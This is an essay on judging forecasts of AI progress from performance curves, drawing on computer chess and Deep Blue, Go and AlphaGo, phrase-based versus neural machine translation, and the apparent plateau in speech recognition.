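The 1986 forecast and the survey come from a book by Levy, an international master, and Monty Newborn. A reader summarised them in a newsgroup discussion, Phelps's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993). Levy made the 1986 forecast by extending a graph of the best programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985. It was wrong by 3 years, while the forecast he made three years later from his own judgement was wrong by 17. The survey covered 43 programmers and strong players at the 1989 computer championship, and its average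 excludes those who answered "never".

Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, moved his date back because of a problem with passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. His program couldn't distinguish passed pawns that would win the game from those that would tie down the pieces defending them. The problem was real, but it didn't prevent a machine from winning four years later.

In the *Scientific American* article *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) extrapolated from a thousandfold increase in speed to a rating of 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record. Yet they wrote only that the extra speed would allow a "serious challenge", and that other improvements might then win the title as soon as 1992. In *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, Alliot (1990) translated an objection from the French commentator Pierre Nolot, who asked why they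 spoke of a challenge when a machine rated 3400 should beat a 2800 player by something like 24–1 in 25 games. Hsu answered that the number was "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it. A good test of any forecast is to work out, as Nolot did, what the extended curve implies in practice and see whether the people who drew it believe that.

The worst error in the 1990 forecast was the date. The new chess chip took more than three years to design, the first ones arrived in September 1995, and the team had to revise them before the 1996 match. Levy's graph plotted ratings against years, so it already included the usual delays in building machines. A graph of ratings against speed needs a separate forecast of when that speed will be available. Chess computers in general got 38 per cent faster each year, and at that rate a 216-fold increase from 1988 would have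 arrived around 2005. IBM's special chips brought the date forward by about eight years.

Many experts still expected Kasparov to win in 1997. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, describes the predictions as decidedly in his favour. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had expected him to win easily, but in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997) also called the human's defeat inevitable, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007". These views are compatible, because a forecaster can be confident that a method will reach its target and still know little about who will win a particular match.

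### Did speed close the gap?

The match is weak evidence about the curve. Deep Blue's score of 58 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 60 points, and Hsu (1999) put its performance at about 2875 but warned against taking six games too seriously. By the formula used for the Fritz matches, its true strength could have been anywhere from 140 points below Kasparov's to 310 above. Deep Thought had been 350 points behind, so the total gain since then was between about 210 and 660 points. That range includes both the 630 points expected from a steady return and the 480 expected from a falling one, so the match doesn't show which is right.

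Levy (1997) returned to the question in a review of twenty years of predictions. He compared them with two extrapolations, one from positions examined per second and the other from the yearly improvement in playing strength. He concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that winning the match didn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. On the rating lists it uses, a program first passed the highest human rating in 2006. Winning one match was therefore an easier target than being the better player.

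Eight years after the match, Newborn said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006) that playing chess better than people had turned out to be "a problem of computation". He thought a faster computer would eventually catch up with a slower one that relied on clever rules, because such rules miss the exceptional moves.

The team that built Deep Blue gave speed less credit. The 1996 version examined only 50 to 100 million positions a second, well short of the planned 150 million, but was still tied with Kasparov after four games. Kasparov then found its weaknesses and won the last two. In his slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu calls speed apparently necessary but perhaps not enough, since strong players learn from a computer's mistakes during a match.

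For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped find positions that the machine evaluated wrongly. The programmers could also change the weight of each feature between games, so that Kasparov couldn't keep exploiting the same fault. Campbell and colleagues name several other causes of the win, including a database of grandmaster games, tables of perfect endgame play and a search that followed forcing lines much further than others. Following those lines usually reduced the ordinary search depth by two plies. At 200 points a ply, the team gave up a nominal 400 points because it thought the forcing lines would gain more.

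In early 1997 a hardware fault made a single new chip run at 7 to 14 per cent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial programs on a home computer. It won all ten games against two of those programs. Hsu thought the result overstated the chip's strength, because the chip kept exploiting the same weaknesses in its opponents, but it does show how much difference chess knowledge could make at equal speed.

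The plan still succeeded for reasons related to the curve. The rules of chess stayed the same, and the best human rating rose only slightly, from Kasparov's peak of 2851 to a record of 2882 by 2020. The measure was also very close to the goal, since ratings and match results both come from winning games. Finally, the work was affordable. The first machine in the series, ChipTest, used parts worth at most $1,000, and Deep Thought began with about $5,000. Deep Blue cost far more, but IBM could afford it and had good reason to pay, since it valued the free publicity from the 1996 match at over $250 million.

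### The price of the same search in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In 1991 the researcher David Wilkins argued that Go was a better subject for AI than chess, according to the programme of *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991). In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to master Go. Hsu wrote in 1999 that this might be well beyond a computer's reach in the near future.

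A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, each ply multiplies the work by √250, or about 16, in Go and by about 6 in chess. A 12-ply search, about the depth Deep Blue reached, would take (250/35)⁶, or roughly 130,000, times as much work in Go as in chess. That is 5.1 tenfold increases, or 37 years of growth at 38 per cent a year.

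Twelve plies would not have been enough to play Go well either. A chess program can get a fair idea of who is ahead by counting the pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and whether a group survives can depend on a fight dozens of moves long. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, explained in his review *AI as Sport* (1997) that a Go player has to divide the board into separate fights, analyse each, and then work out how they affect one another. Chess programs had managed without this skill by doing far more computation. In Go there was no usable curve to extend, because nobody had an evaluation function that made deeper search improve play.

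### Random playouts

In 2006 programmers found a way around the evaluation problem. The program plays thousands of games, called playouts, from the current position to the end with random or nearly random moves. It counts the territory at the end of each playout and prefers the moves that win most often. It needs no evaluation function because a finished game is easy to score.

Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone combined playouts with a growing search tree, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. A common version, from Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, chooses the next move to test by the highest value of

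w/m + c × √(ln M / m)

where m is the number of playouts the move has had, w is the number it won, M is the total for all moves, and c sets how much the program explores. Take c = 1, and suppose one move has won 60 of its 100 playouts and another 5 of its 10. The formula gives the first 0.82 and the second 1.19, so the program tests the second, which it knows less about. As playouts accumulate, the second term shrinks and the better move gets most of the attention. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with unlimited playouts the method finds the best move.

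Go players even out a difference in strength by letting the weaker side place extra stones first, and the number of stones programs needed against professionals at first fell quickly. In 2008 MoGo, running on 800 processors, beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and by 2012 Zen needed only four. At that pace, 1.4 stones a year, programs would have caught up with professionals in about 2015. But in 2014 they still needed four stones, and Coulom told *Wired* that an even game might be ten years away.

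Measurements had already shown diminishing returns from extra playouts. In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) matched two versions of MoGo, one with twice as many playouts as the other. On the full board, the doubled version won about 90 per cent of games against 1,000 playouts a move, but under 60 per cent against 256,000. The gain per doubling had dropped from almost 400 Elo points to about 60. In some positions more time didn't help at all, because the playouts kept giving wrong results for the same kind of fight.

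### AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1 without a handicap. Lee had expected to lose one game at most. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes an earlier version, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and the playouts but added two neural networks. The policy network learned to suggest likely moves by training on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, so the search could ignore most of the 250 possible moves. The value network learned to estimate the chance of winning directly from the board by training on positions from games the program had played against itself. AlphaGo judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a playout.

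The team also tested the program on a single machine with some of these parts removed. With playouts alone, its rating was 1457. Adding the policy network raised it to 2416, and adding the value network raised it to 2890. Thompson and colleagues' historical figure for Go was 246 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, gaining the same 1,433 points through hardware would have taken 5.8 tenfold increases, or almost 700,000 times the compute. This comparison is rough, and it leaves out the compute and the human games used to train the networks.

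Extra hardware still helped the new program. Going from 48 processors and 8 graphics chips to 1,920 and 280 added 278 points, or about 180 per tenfold increase. But between October and March, DeepMind's program improved by about 600 points, mainly through larger networks and more training. It also ran on faster chips. At 180 points per tenfold increase, getting the same gain from extra hardware alone would have taken more than 2,000 times as much of it.

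The curve for random playouts gave little support to the feasibility claim, since returns were shrinking and the handicap had stopped falling. The method claim had a mathematical proof behind it, but the proof assumed unlimited playouts, which no computer can run. The curve couldn't be used to judge the field claim, that researchers would reach the goal somehow, because it contained no information about a network that didn't exist yet. Coulom's estimate of ten years was reasonable given the programs he knew.

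Hsu made the opposite mistake. In *Cracking Go*, a 2007 article, he predicted that a machine using Deep Blue's kind of brute-force search would play at world-champion level within ten years. A machine did reach that level within ten years, but it used a different method, which examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. The accuracy of his date is therefore not evidence that he was right about the method.

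### When the price moves

The cost of closing a gap changes over time. Deep Blue needed 480 special chips in 1997, but in 2005 Newborn thought an ordinary PC was probably as good.

Prices now fall much faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in about eleven months. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. That 750-fold fall was much faster than the average. But these prices are for scores that some model has already reached. They don't include the cost of reaching a score for the first time, which a developer still short of its goal has to pay.

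The supply of chips is a better guide to how long the remaining increases in compute would take. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Suppose a developer's purchases grow as fast as the market and closing the gap requires three more tenfold increases in compute. With the same performance curve, that would take just under four years at the 2023 rate and seven and a half at the present rate.

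## Finding what limits a method: statistical machine translation

Extra compute helps a method only if compute is what limits it, so a developer should find out what limits a method before buying ten times as much of any input. In 2008 a group at the University of Bristol ran experiments to find out what limited the standard method of machine translation, then listed the remedies they expected to work. Another method replaced the standard one within eight years, so we can check their predictions.

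### A table of phrases and a model of English

The standard method was phrase-based statistical translation. A training program took text that people had already translated, lined up the words of each sentence with those of its translation, and stored the matching runs of words in a table with a probability for each pair. Given the French sentence "le chat noir dort", the system might find "the black cat" for the first three words and either "sleeps" or "is sleeping" for the last. A second component, the language model, estimated how natural a piece of English was by counting short runs of words in a large amount of English text. For a foreign sentence f, the system searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

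P(e) × P(f | e)

where the language model supplies P(e) and the phrase table supplies P(f | e). Later versions gave each component an adjustable weight.

The table needs *parallel text*, meaning sentences paired with their translations, which people have to produce. The language model needs only ordinary English, and the web has a vast amount of it.

*Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2005), a set of tutorial slides, lists four possible sources of error in such a system. Some errors are unavoidable because the sentence is ambiguous. Others occur because the model is too simple to represent the right translation, because it had too little text to learn from (or learned from it badly), or because the search missed the best translation the model allowed. More text mainly reduces learning errors, so its value depends on how many of the errors are of that kind.

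### Half a point per doubling

Franz Och joined Google in 2004 and gave a keynote talk at a translation workshop the following year. He showed a bar chart one bar at a time, and each bar was higher than the last and stood for a system trained on more text. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), one of whom was in the room, recall in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that the audience realised within a minute that sheer quantity of text had overtaken years of research. They also recall that the largest system used well over a trillion words, but a similar chart in Och's tutorial slides from September 2005 stops at 219 billion.

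That chart shows BLEU scores for translation from Arabic to English. The language model's training text grew from 75 million words to 18 billion, or nearly eight doublings, before Google added the 219 billion words from the web. According to Och, each doubling of news text added 0.5 BLEU points and each doubling of parallel text added 2.5. Doubling the parallel text therefore helped as much as doubling the news text five times, to 32 times the original amount. News text was so much cheaper that adding more of it could still be the better use of money.

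Och's slides also include a target, the estimated score of 63 that human translators got when he compared each one's work with that of the others. Google's system scored about 53. Doubling both kinds of text should add 3 points, so closing the 10-point gap would take 3.3 doublings, or ten times as much of each. It would take four doublings of parallel text alone, or twenty doublings of news text alone, which is a million times as much. Och extended the line by only two doublings, to a score of 59.

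The calculation estimates that matching the human BLEU score would take ten times as much text, which seems affordable for a company like Google. Translating as well as a person would probably have taken much more. Och warned that on some tests the machine had already beaten the estimated human score, though its translations were still worse to read. He concluded that BLEU couldn't rank translations of human quality, a problem that returned in the later dispute over human parity.

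*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007), a Google paper that Och co-wrote, extended the language model's training text to 2 trillion words. BLEU kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text. At half a point per doubling, the 3.2 doublings from 219 billion words to 2 trillion would add 1.6 points. The real gain may well have been smaller, because most web text isn't news.

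### Which text, and for which job?

The fullest measurements of these returns came a few years later. In *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data* (2012), Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini trained phrase-based systems on up to 18 million French-English sentence pairs and 5 million Chinese-English pairs. They tested each system on sentences from the same source as its training text and on sentences from elsewhere.

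| Training text | Test sentences | BLEU points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, United Nations | Same source | 2.1 |
| Chinese–English, United Nations | Other sources, including news | 0.6 |
| French–English, official websites | Same source | 1.5 |
| French–English, official websites | Medicines agency documents | 1.1 |
| French–English, official websites | News | 0.6 |

Most of the curves were almost exactly straight on a logarithmic scale, and the French ones showed no sign of slowing near the largest size. But the slope depended heavily on what the system had to translate. Gaining another 6 BLEU points from the Chinese system would take about seven times as much text if its users translate United Nations documents, but about a thousand times as much (ten doublings) if they translate news. The easiest way to measure a learning curve is to hold back part of the training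 text as a test set, which gives the lower estimate even if users will translate a different kind of text.

The same experiments separated the two inputs. With d_L words for the language model and d_T for the phrase table, the paper fitted

BLEU = a_L × log₂(d_L) + a_T × log₂(d_T) + constant

and found that text for the phrase table contributed about 30 per cent more than text for the language model. If a doubling of both adds 1.5 points, as in French, the shares are about 0.85 and 0.65. That is a long way from Och's ratio of five to one. The language pairs, test sets and starting amounts were all different, so a developer shouldn't expect to borrow either ratio for another system.

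### Testing a system on sentences it has already seen

A straight line like these shows what the next few points will require, but not whether the method could ever translate well. The Bristol group's earlier experiments addressed that question directly. *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System* (Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini, 2008) used Moses, a free phrase-based program, and 1.26 million Spanish–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament. The group drew ten random samples at each of 20 sizes, from 5 per cent of the collection to an amount equal to the whole, and trained a separate system on each of the 200 samples.

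The researchers scored translations with NIST, a metric related to BLEU that gives more credit for matching rarer runs of words and has no fixed maximum. The best systems scored about 7.5 on 2,000 new sentences. On sentences from their own training text, systems scored about 11. Scoring the reference translation against itself gave about 15, the highest score possible on that test.

A system that only stored whole sentences would do well on the second test without being able to translate. The group limited phrase table entries to seven words and used test sentences that were mostly longer than twenty, so the system had to break them up and assemble the translations from pieces. They also checked that the great majority of the sentences did not appear whole in the table.

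The score of 11 on familiar sentences therefore measures the method's *capacity*, meaning what it can represent when it has seen everything it needs. If the system had scored 7.5 on these sentences, as it did on new ones, extra text would have been nearly pointless, because the problem would have been in the model or the search. Since it scored much higher, a large part of the shortfall on new sentences came from things it hadn't learned.

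The size of that part is less certain. A rare seven-word phrase may occur only once in the training text, in which case the only translation in the table is the one in the reference. With unlimited text, the table would also contain other correct translations of the phrase, and the system's output would match the reference less often. So 11 is a generous upper limit, and the true ceiling for unlimited text of this kind is probably between 7.5 and 11. The method's limits don't explain all of the remaining gap to 15 either, because a second human translator would also choose different words from the first and score well below 15.

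This test works best on methods with limited memory. A program that stored every training sentence would score 15 on those sentences and fail on all others, and a large enough neural network can come close to that. A perfect score on training examples shows that a method has enough memory, but it is very weak evidence of how the method would do with more data.

### How far away was the ceiling?

The learning curve on new sentences can be used to estimate roughly how much more text it would take to raise the score from 7.5 to 11. All the scores on the group's chart lie between 6.8 and 7.6, so the rise from the smallest samples to the largest was at most 0.8. The amount of text grew twentyfold, but the number of different sentence pairs grew only about 13-fold, or 3.7 doublings, because the group drew its samples with replacement. The same pair could come up more than once, so a sample as big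 as the whole collection contained only about 63 per cent of the different pairs in it.

The return is therefore at most 0.22 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining 3.5 points would take at least 16 doublings, or about 65,000 times as much text. Since the starting point was about 800,000 different sentence pairs, that would be more than 50 billion pairs. The French–English collection of 2012, one of the largest then available, had 18 million.

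Turchi and colleagues thought the curve was growing even more slowly than a power law, which surprised them. Repeated sentences in their samples may partly explain this. Because the same pair could be drawn more than once, doubling the sample from half the size of the collection to its full size added only about 61 per cent more distinct pairs. When the 2012 study drew samples without repeats, the curves were straight on a logarithmic scale.

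### Were the probabilities wrong?

More text adds entries to a phrase-based system's tables and improves the probabilities of existing entries. If bad probabilities were the main problem, a better statistical method might fix them without new text.

To find out, the Bristol group deliberately added random errors to the probabilities. At the highest setting, the program replaced each probability p with a random number between 0 and 2p. The paper reports that this lowered the NIST score by 10 per cent, but every score on its chart lies between 6.6 and 6.85, a range of less than 4 per cent. By either figure, the system could lose most of the precision in its probabilities and still translate almost as well.

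They concluded that the lists of phrases, not the numbers beside them, held most of the system's knowledge. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because this kind of noise leaves big differences mostly intact. If the table gives one translation a probability of 0.6 and a rival 0.01, the noise puts the rival ahead less than one time in a hundred. A rival at 0.2 gets ahead only one time in six. Fine differences between probabilities evidently didn't matter much, but a system that couldn't tell common translations from rare ones would surely have done far worse.

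The group also ran this test on only one system, trained on about 63,000 sentence pairs. That was the smallest training set in the study, so gaps in the table were at their worst. A system with a much fuller table might depend more on choosing well among its entries.

### Why each doubling bought so little

Turchi and colleagues blamed the slow growth mostly on Zipf's law, the observation that the k-th most common word in a large text has a frequency of roughly c/k, where c is a constant. Suppose the phrases a system needs follow the same rule. By the reasoning given earlier for a learner that knows only the words it has met, n phrases of training text cover roughly the first c × n phrases on the list. Doubling the text brings in the phrases between rank c × n and rank 2c × n, and their combined frequency is about

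c × ln 2

The formula no longer contains n, the amount of text, so every doubling covers the same extra share of what people write. For a list of a million phrases, c is about 0.07, so that share is about 5 per cent. Each such gain requires doubling the length of the system's table, and the new entries are on average half as common as the previous batch.

This simple model gives a log-linear curve, like those Och and the Bristol group measured. If the list of phrases were fixed, the curve would level off once the system had learned them all. Real language has no such list because people keep producing new names and combinations. The tables in the Bristol group's systems kept growing at every size.

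The table also treats its entries as unrelated. A system that has learned to translate "the lorry broke down" can't use that entry for "the van broke down", even though the two sentences are almost the same. It has to find the second phrase in its training text or build the translation from shorter pieces, which may not fit together as well. So the method partly caused the shortage of data. A method that could apply what it learned from sentences about lorries to sentences about vans would have needed less text.

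### How the forecasts turned out

The 2008 paper doubted that more text from the same source would make a significant difference. The later curves agree with the measurements behind this view, but the 2012 study drew a different lesson, that even a moderate increase in data would outweigh the small gains researchers got from adjusting their models. Both conclusions fit the same straight line. Adding text was still one of the more reliable ways to gain a point or two, but researchers were never going to find 65,000 times as much of it.

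The paper also predicted little gain from new ways of estimating probabilities. In the same year, *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Schwenk and Koehn, 2008) reported a gain of more than 2 BLEU points over a strong system from using a "continuous space" language model, an early neural network, to choose among the system's candidate translations. At Och's rate for news text, that gain would have taken four doublings.

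The damage test couldn't have detected this possibility. It changed the numbers in an existing table, and the damage hardly mattered, but that doesn't show that a different component would work no better in the table's place. A neural language model has no table, and it can give a sensible probability to a word sequence that never occurred in its training text. This relieved the shortage that the group had found, whether one counts it as better estimation or as a new representation.

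The group recommended adding linguistic rules and letting the system request translations of the sentences it most needed. Adding rules made sense given the diagnosis, because if a table contains one form of a Spanish verb, a rule can generate the rest without new text. Many researchers tried to use grammar in this period, and it often helped when there was little training text. But Saphra and colleagues report that this work left no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics. Google tested the promising ideas at full scale, and its statistical system was still based on a phrase table when the company retired it.

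The second recommendation is harder to judge. The 2012 results support the reasoning behind it, since doubling the right kind of text helped two or three times as much as doubling the wrong kind. The group's related suggestion, to use linguistic rules to generate artificial training text from existing text, did well in a different form. Developers later generated such text without linguistic rules through *back translation*, in which a system translates ordinary text from the output language into the input language to make extra sentence pairs. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) lists back translation among the innovations that translation research gave to large language models.

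Near the end of its discussion, the paper acknowledged that a radically different way of representing language might change all of these limits and "might be worth considering". This was the paper's most accurate forecast, though it had the least support.

### The switch to neural translation

A neural translation system replaces the table with a network, and nobody supplies it with phrases or grammatical rules. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, which training adjusts so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Some of what it learns from sentences about lorries therefore applies to sentences about vans. In a system with an encoder and a decoder, like Google's translation models, each choice of word depends on the whole source sentence and on the translation so far.

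The encoder–decoder design predates the Bristol experiments. Saphra and colleagues trace it to 1997, and the first use of a neural language model in statistical translation to 2006. The design became practical when graphics processors made it feasible to train large networks. Researchers revived it in 2013, and over the next two years they added *attention*, which lets the decoder draw on the relevant source words. Neural systems soon dominated WMT, the field's annual competition, and Google Translate announced its switch in 2016.

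Saphra and colleagues describe this as an abrupt end to a decade of growth. Koehn, who helped to create phrase-based translation, calls the development of the Transformer "a gradual evolution" from neural language models that WMT entrants had been using since 2011. These accounts can both be true, because neural components improved over many years inside systems built around a phrase table, and then a system without one overtook those systems within a couple of competitions. A plot of only the winning score each year would not have shown the neural components' gradual improvement.

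Statistical machine translation wasn't held back by a shortage of ordinary text. Koehn points out that WMT entrants in 2014 could use a language model trained on 976 billion words and word pieces of English from the web, about 120 times the 8 billion he gives for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Counting short runs of words in all that text improved translations by only about a point. GPT-2 learned far more from much less text because its network could use a longer context and share what it learned between similar words.

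The 2008 paper's diagnosis of the phrase-based method holds up well. New phrases were adding less and less, the method could represent better translations than it produced, and nobody found the text needed to close the gap. The paper was good evidence against the feasibility claim. It also gave a reason to doubt the method claim, since the score stopped at 11 even on familiar sentences.

As in Go, a forecaster couldn't judge the field claim from the old method's curves. The experiments showed that a successor would have to learn much more from each sentence, but not that anyone would build one, or that it would come from neural networks instead of linguistics. A forecaster in 2008 also needed to look at the gains from rival methods, and the 2 points from Schwenk and Koehn's language model were one of the few clues available.

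### Two curves that cross

Even after neural translation existed, a researcher who carefully compared it with statistical translation on a small collection of text would have rejected it. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) reproduces BLEU scores for English–Spanish systems that Koehn and Rebecca Knowles had published the year before. The systems were trained on eleven amounts of parallel text, doubling each time from 0.4 million words to 385.7 million. The last column gives scores for systems that also use a language model trained on 2 billion words of the same kind of text as the test.

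| Parallel text (million words) | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with big language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 1.5 | 11.9 | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| 6 | 18.2 | 22.2 | 26.9 |
| 12 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 24 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 193 | 30.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| 386 | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

With 0.4 million words, the neural system was practically useless. It overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million words, but didn't overtake the phrase-based system with the big language model until somewhere between 96 and 193 million. A researcher with 6 million words would have seen the neural system trailing the plain system by 4 points and the stronger one by nearly 9, and might reasonably have dropped it.

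The gain from each doubling of the data was a better guide than the scores themselves. Between 3 and 6 million words, the neural system gained 3.5 points and the plain phrase-based system gained 1.0. At those rates, the neural system would have caught up after another 1.6 doublings, at about 18 million words, which is close to what happened. The same calculation predicts that it would catch the stronger system at about 50 million words. It actually took two or three times as much data, because the neural gains were shrinking. Still, anyone who made the calculation would have known that the neural system was likely to overtake both with the amount of text already available.

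Those neural gains shrank a lot. The final doubling added 0.8 points to both the neural score and the plain phrase-based one, so the neural system's lead stayed at 2.5. At its recent rate of 0.8 to 1 point per doubling, the phrase-based system would have needed roughly six to nine times as much parallel text to match the neural system's best BLEU score. BLEU may understate the difference, though. Saphra and colleagues note that researchers suspected as early as 2005 that a score based on matching phrases might favour phrase-based systems.

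The table can also be used to check Och's figure of half a point per doubling. If the plain system's language model used only the Spanish half of the parallel text, the extra 2 billion words doubled its data about 12 times at the smallest size and about two and a half times at the largest. The gains were 5.4 and 1.8 points, or about 0.4 and 0.7 points per doubling. This is close to what Och found twelve years earlier for a different pair of languages.

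The crossing point also depends on how well the developers tuned each system. Small neural networks can be very sensitive to their settings, as Lourie and colleagues found with small language models, so more careful tuning might have put the crossing at a smaller amount of text. The crossing point is also specific to the two systems compared, and a later neural system could need much less text to outperform the statistical one.

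For a language with little parallel text, the choice of method depends partly on money. RWS's *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* summarises a 2021 study by Gordon and colleagues that examined such a case, assuming that new translations cost $10 per kilobyte. A word and the space after it take about six bytes, so 15 million words would cost about $900,000. On the English–Spanish figures, a developer with a tenth of that budget would have done better to stay with phrase-based translation.

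Gordon and colleagues first predicted the loss and then converted it to BLEU with a formula that is approximately exponential:

BLEU = C × e^(−k × L)

Here L is the loss, and C and k are fitted constants. Under this formula, reducing the loss by a given amount always multiplies the BLEU score by the same factor. The constants differed between language pairs, and even between settings for the same pair, and the fit was best for scores above 15. A developer starting with almost no data would therefore be using the formula where it is least reliable, and would lack the data needed to estimate its constants.

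### Translation after the switch

General-purpose large language models have since replaced neural translation systems of that kind. They first appeared at WMT as an alternative in 2023, and by November 2025 they made up "essentially all submissions", according to Koehn. He rejects the idea that they learned to translate without any translated text, and says it is certainly untrue of current models. So parallel text is still an input, but a developer who looks only at the total size of the training text can't tell how much of it is parallel.

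WMT's organisers also have trouble measuring translation quality now. They have moved from BLEU to trained scoring programs such as COMET, and Koehn asks whether automatic scores are becoming unreliable as translations improve. Human judges often disagree with one another, and WMT has tried several ways of collecting their judgments. Slator's *LLM in Machine Translation Challenges* reports a study of large language models in which automatic and human scores had a moderate negative correlation. If that held more widely, developers who chose the system with the best automatic score would tend to get worse translations.

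The same study found that translation quality still depended strongly on how much text was available in each language. In 2023 Saphra and colleagues wrote that machine translation remained impossible for the vast majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Many of those languages may never have 15 million words of parallel text.

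## Judging a plateau: speech recognition since the 1990s

Phrase-based translation was still improving slowly when another method overtook it, but speech recognition seemed to have stopped improving altogether. In 2010 a widely discussed article argued that accuracy had been flat for nine years, well short of human level. Seven years later, machines matched human transcribers on a standard test of telephone calls. A *plateau* is a period in which measured results stop improving, whatever the cause. The published record is good enough to show the causes of this one.

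### The official tests

From the late 1980s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular tests of research groups' speech recognisers. NIST's chart *Speech to Text*, which covers 1988 to 2003, has a separate error curve for each kind of speech. Researchers began with speech read aloud, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words, and then moved on to harder material such as broadcasts and telephone conversations.

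*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error on broadcast news fell from 16.2 per cent in 1997 to 13.5 per cent in 1998. Telephone conversations were much harder. The machine error on them was 43 per cent in Lippmann's 1997 comparison, and 25 to 30 per cent about five years later, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*.

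At that point DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text) programme. The agency wanted a fivefold cut in errors on telephone speech within five years and a threefold cut in errors on broadcast speech within three and a half. Meeting either goal required removing about 27 per cent of the remaining errors every year. The recognisers also had to become much faster, and DARPA would check results against yearly targets to decide whether to continue.

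NIST normally used new recordings each time, which makes it hard to compare one year's results with the next. EARS therefore added a "progress test" whose recordings never changed. The first two rows below and all the targets come from *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004). The telephone result for 2004 comes from *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005).

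| Year | Telephone target (%) | Telephone result (%) | Broadcast target (%) | Broadcast result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | – | 27.8 | – | 18.0 |
| 2003 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.3 |
| 2004 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 9.6 | – |
| 2005 | 10.0 | no test | 6.0 | no test |
| 2007 | 5.6 | no test | – | – |

On the same telephone recordings, the error rate halved in two years, slightly faster than DARPA had asked for. For broadcasts, *The BBN RT04 English Broadcast News Transcription System* (Nguyen, Xiang and colleagues, 2005) reports that the 2004 system made about 22 per cent fewer errors than the 2003 system on other recordings. A cut of that size from the best 2003 results would give an error rate of 9.6 to 9.9 per cent, roughly on target.

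These measurements then stopped. EARS ended after the 2004 tests, before it reached its hardest targets. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* last lists telephone conversations in October 2004, and the tests of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings.

### "Rest in Peas"

In his 2010 blog post *Rest in Peas*, Robert Fortner argued that accuracy on conversational speech had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80 per cent, compared with the 98 per cent people could reach, and that more data or computing power made no difference. He wrote that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had checked again in 2006 and found no change. He also wrote that DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, NIST had quietly stopped testing, and the approach of the past two decades had reached a dead end. Fortner thought this also removed a necessary step towards the expected arrival of artificial intelligence.

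He also gave 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech. The last test was in 2004, and the error rate halved in those two years. An error rate of 13.5 per cent corresponds to an accuracy of about 86 per cent, on recordings where the 2002 systems had managed 72 per cent.

As evidence that the field's leaders agreed with him, Fortner quoted their remark that nobody can "predict and collect separate data for any and all types of speech". Baker, Deng and colleagues made the remark in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009), while arguing for recognisers that could adapt to new kinds of speech from a few examples. They also wrote there that performance "consistently improves when more relevant data are available".

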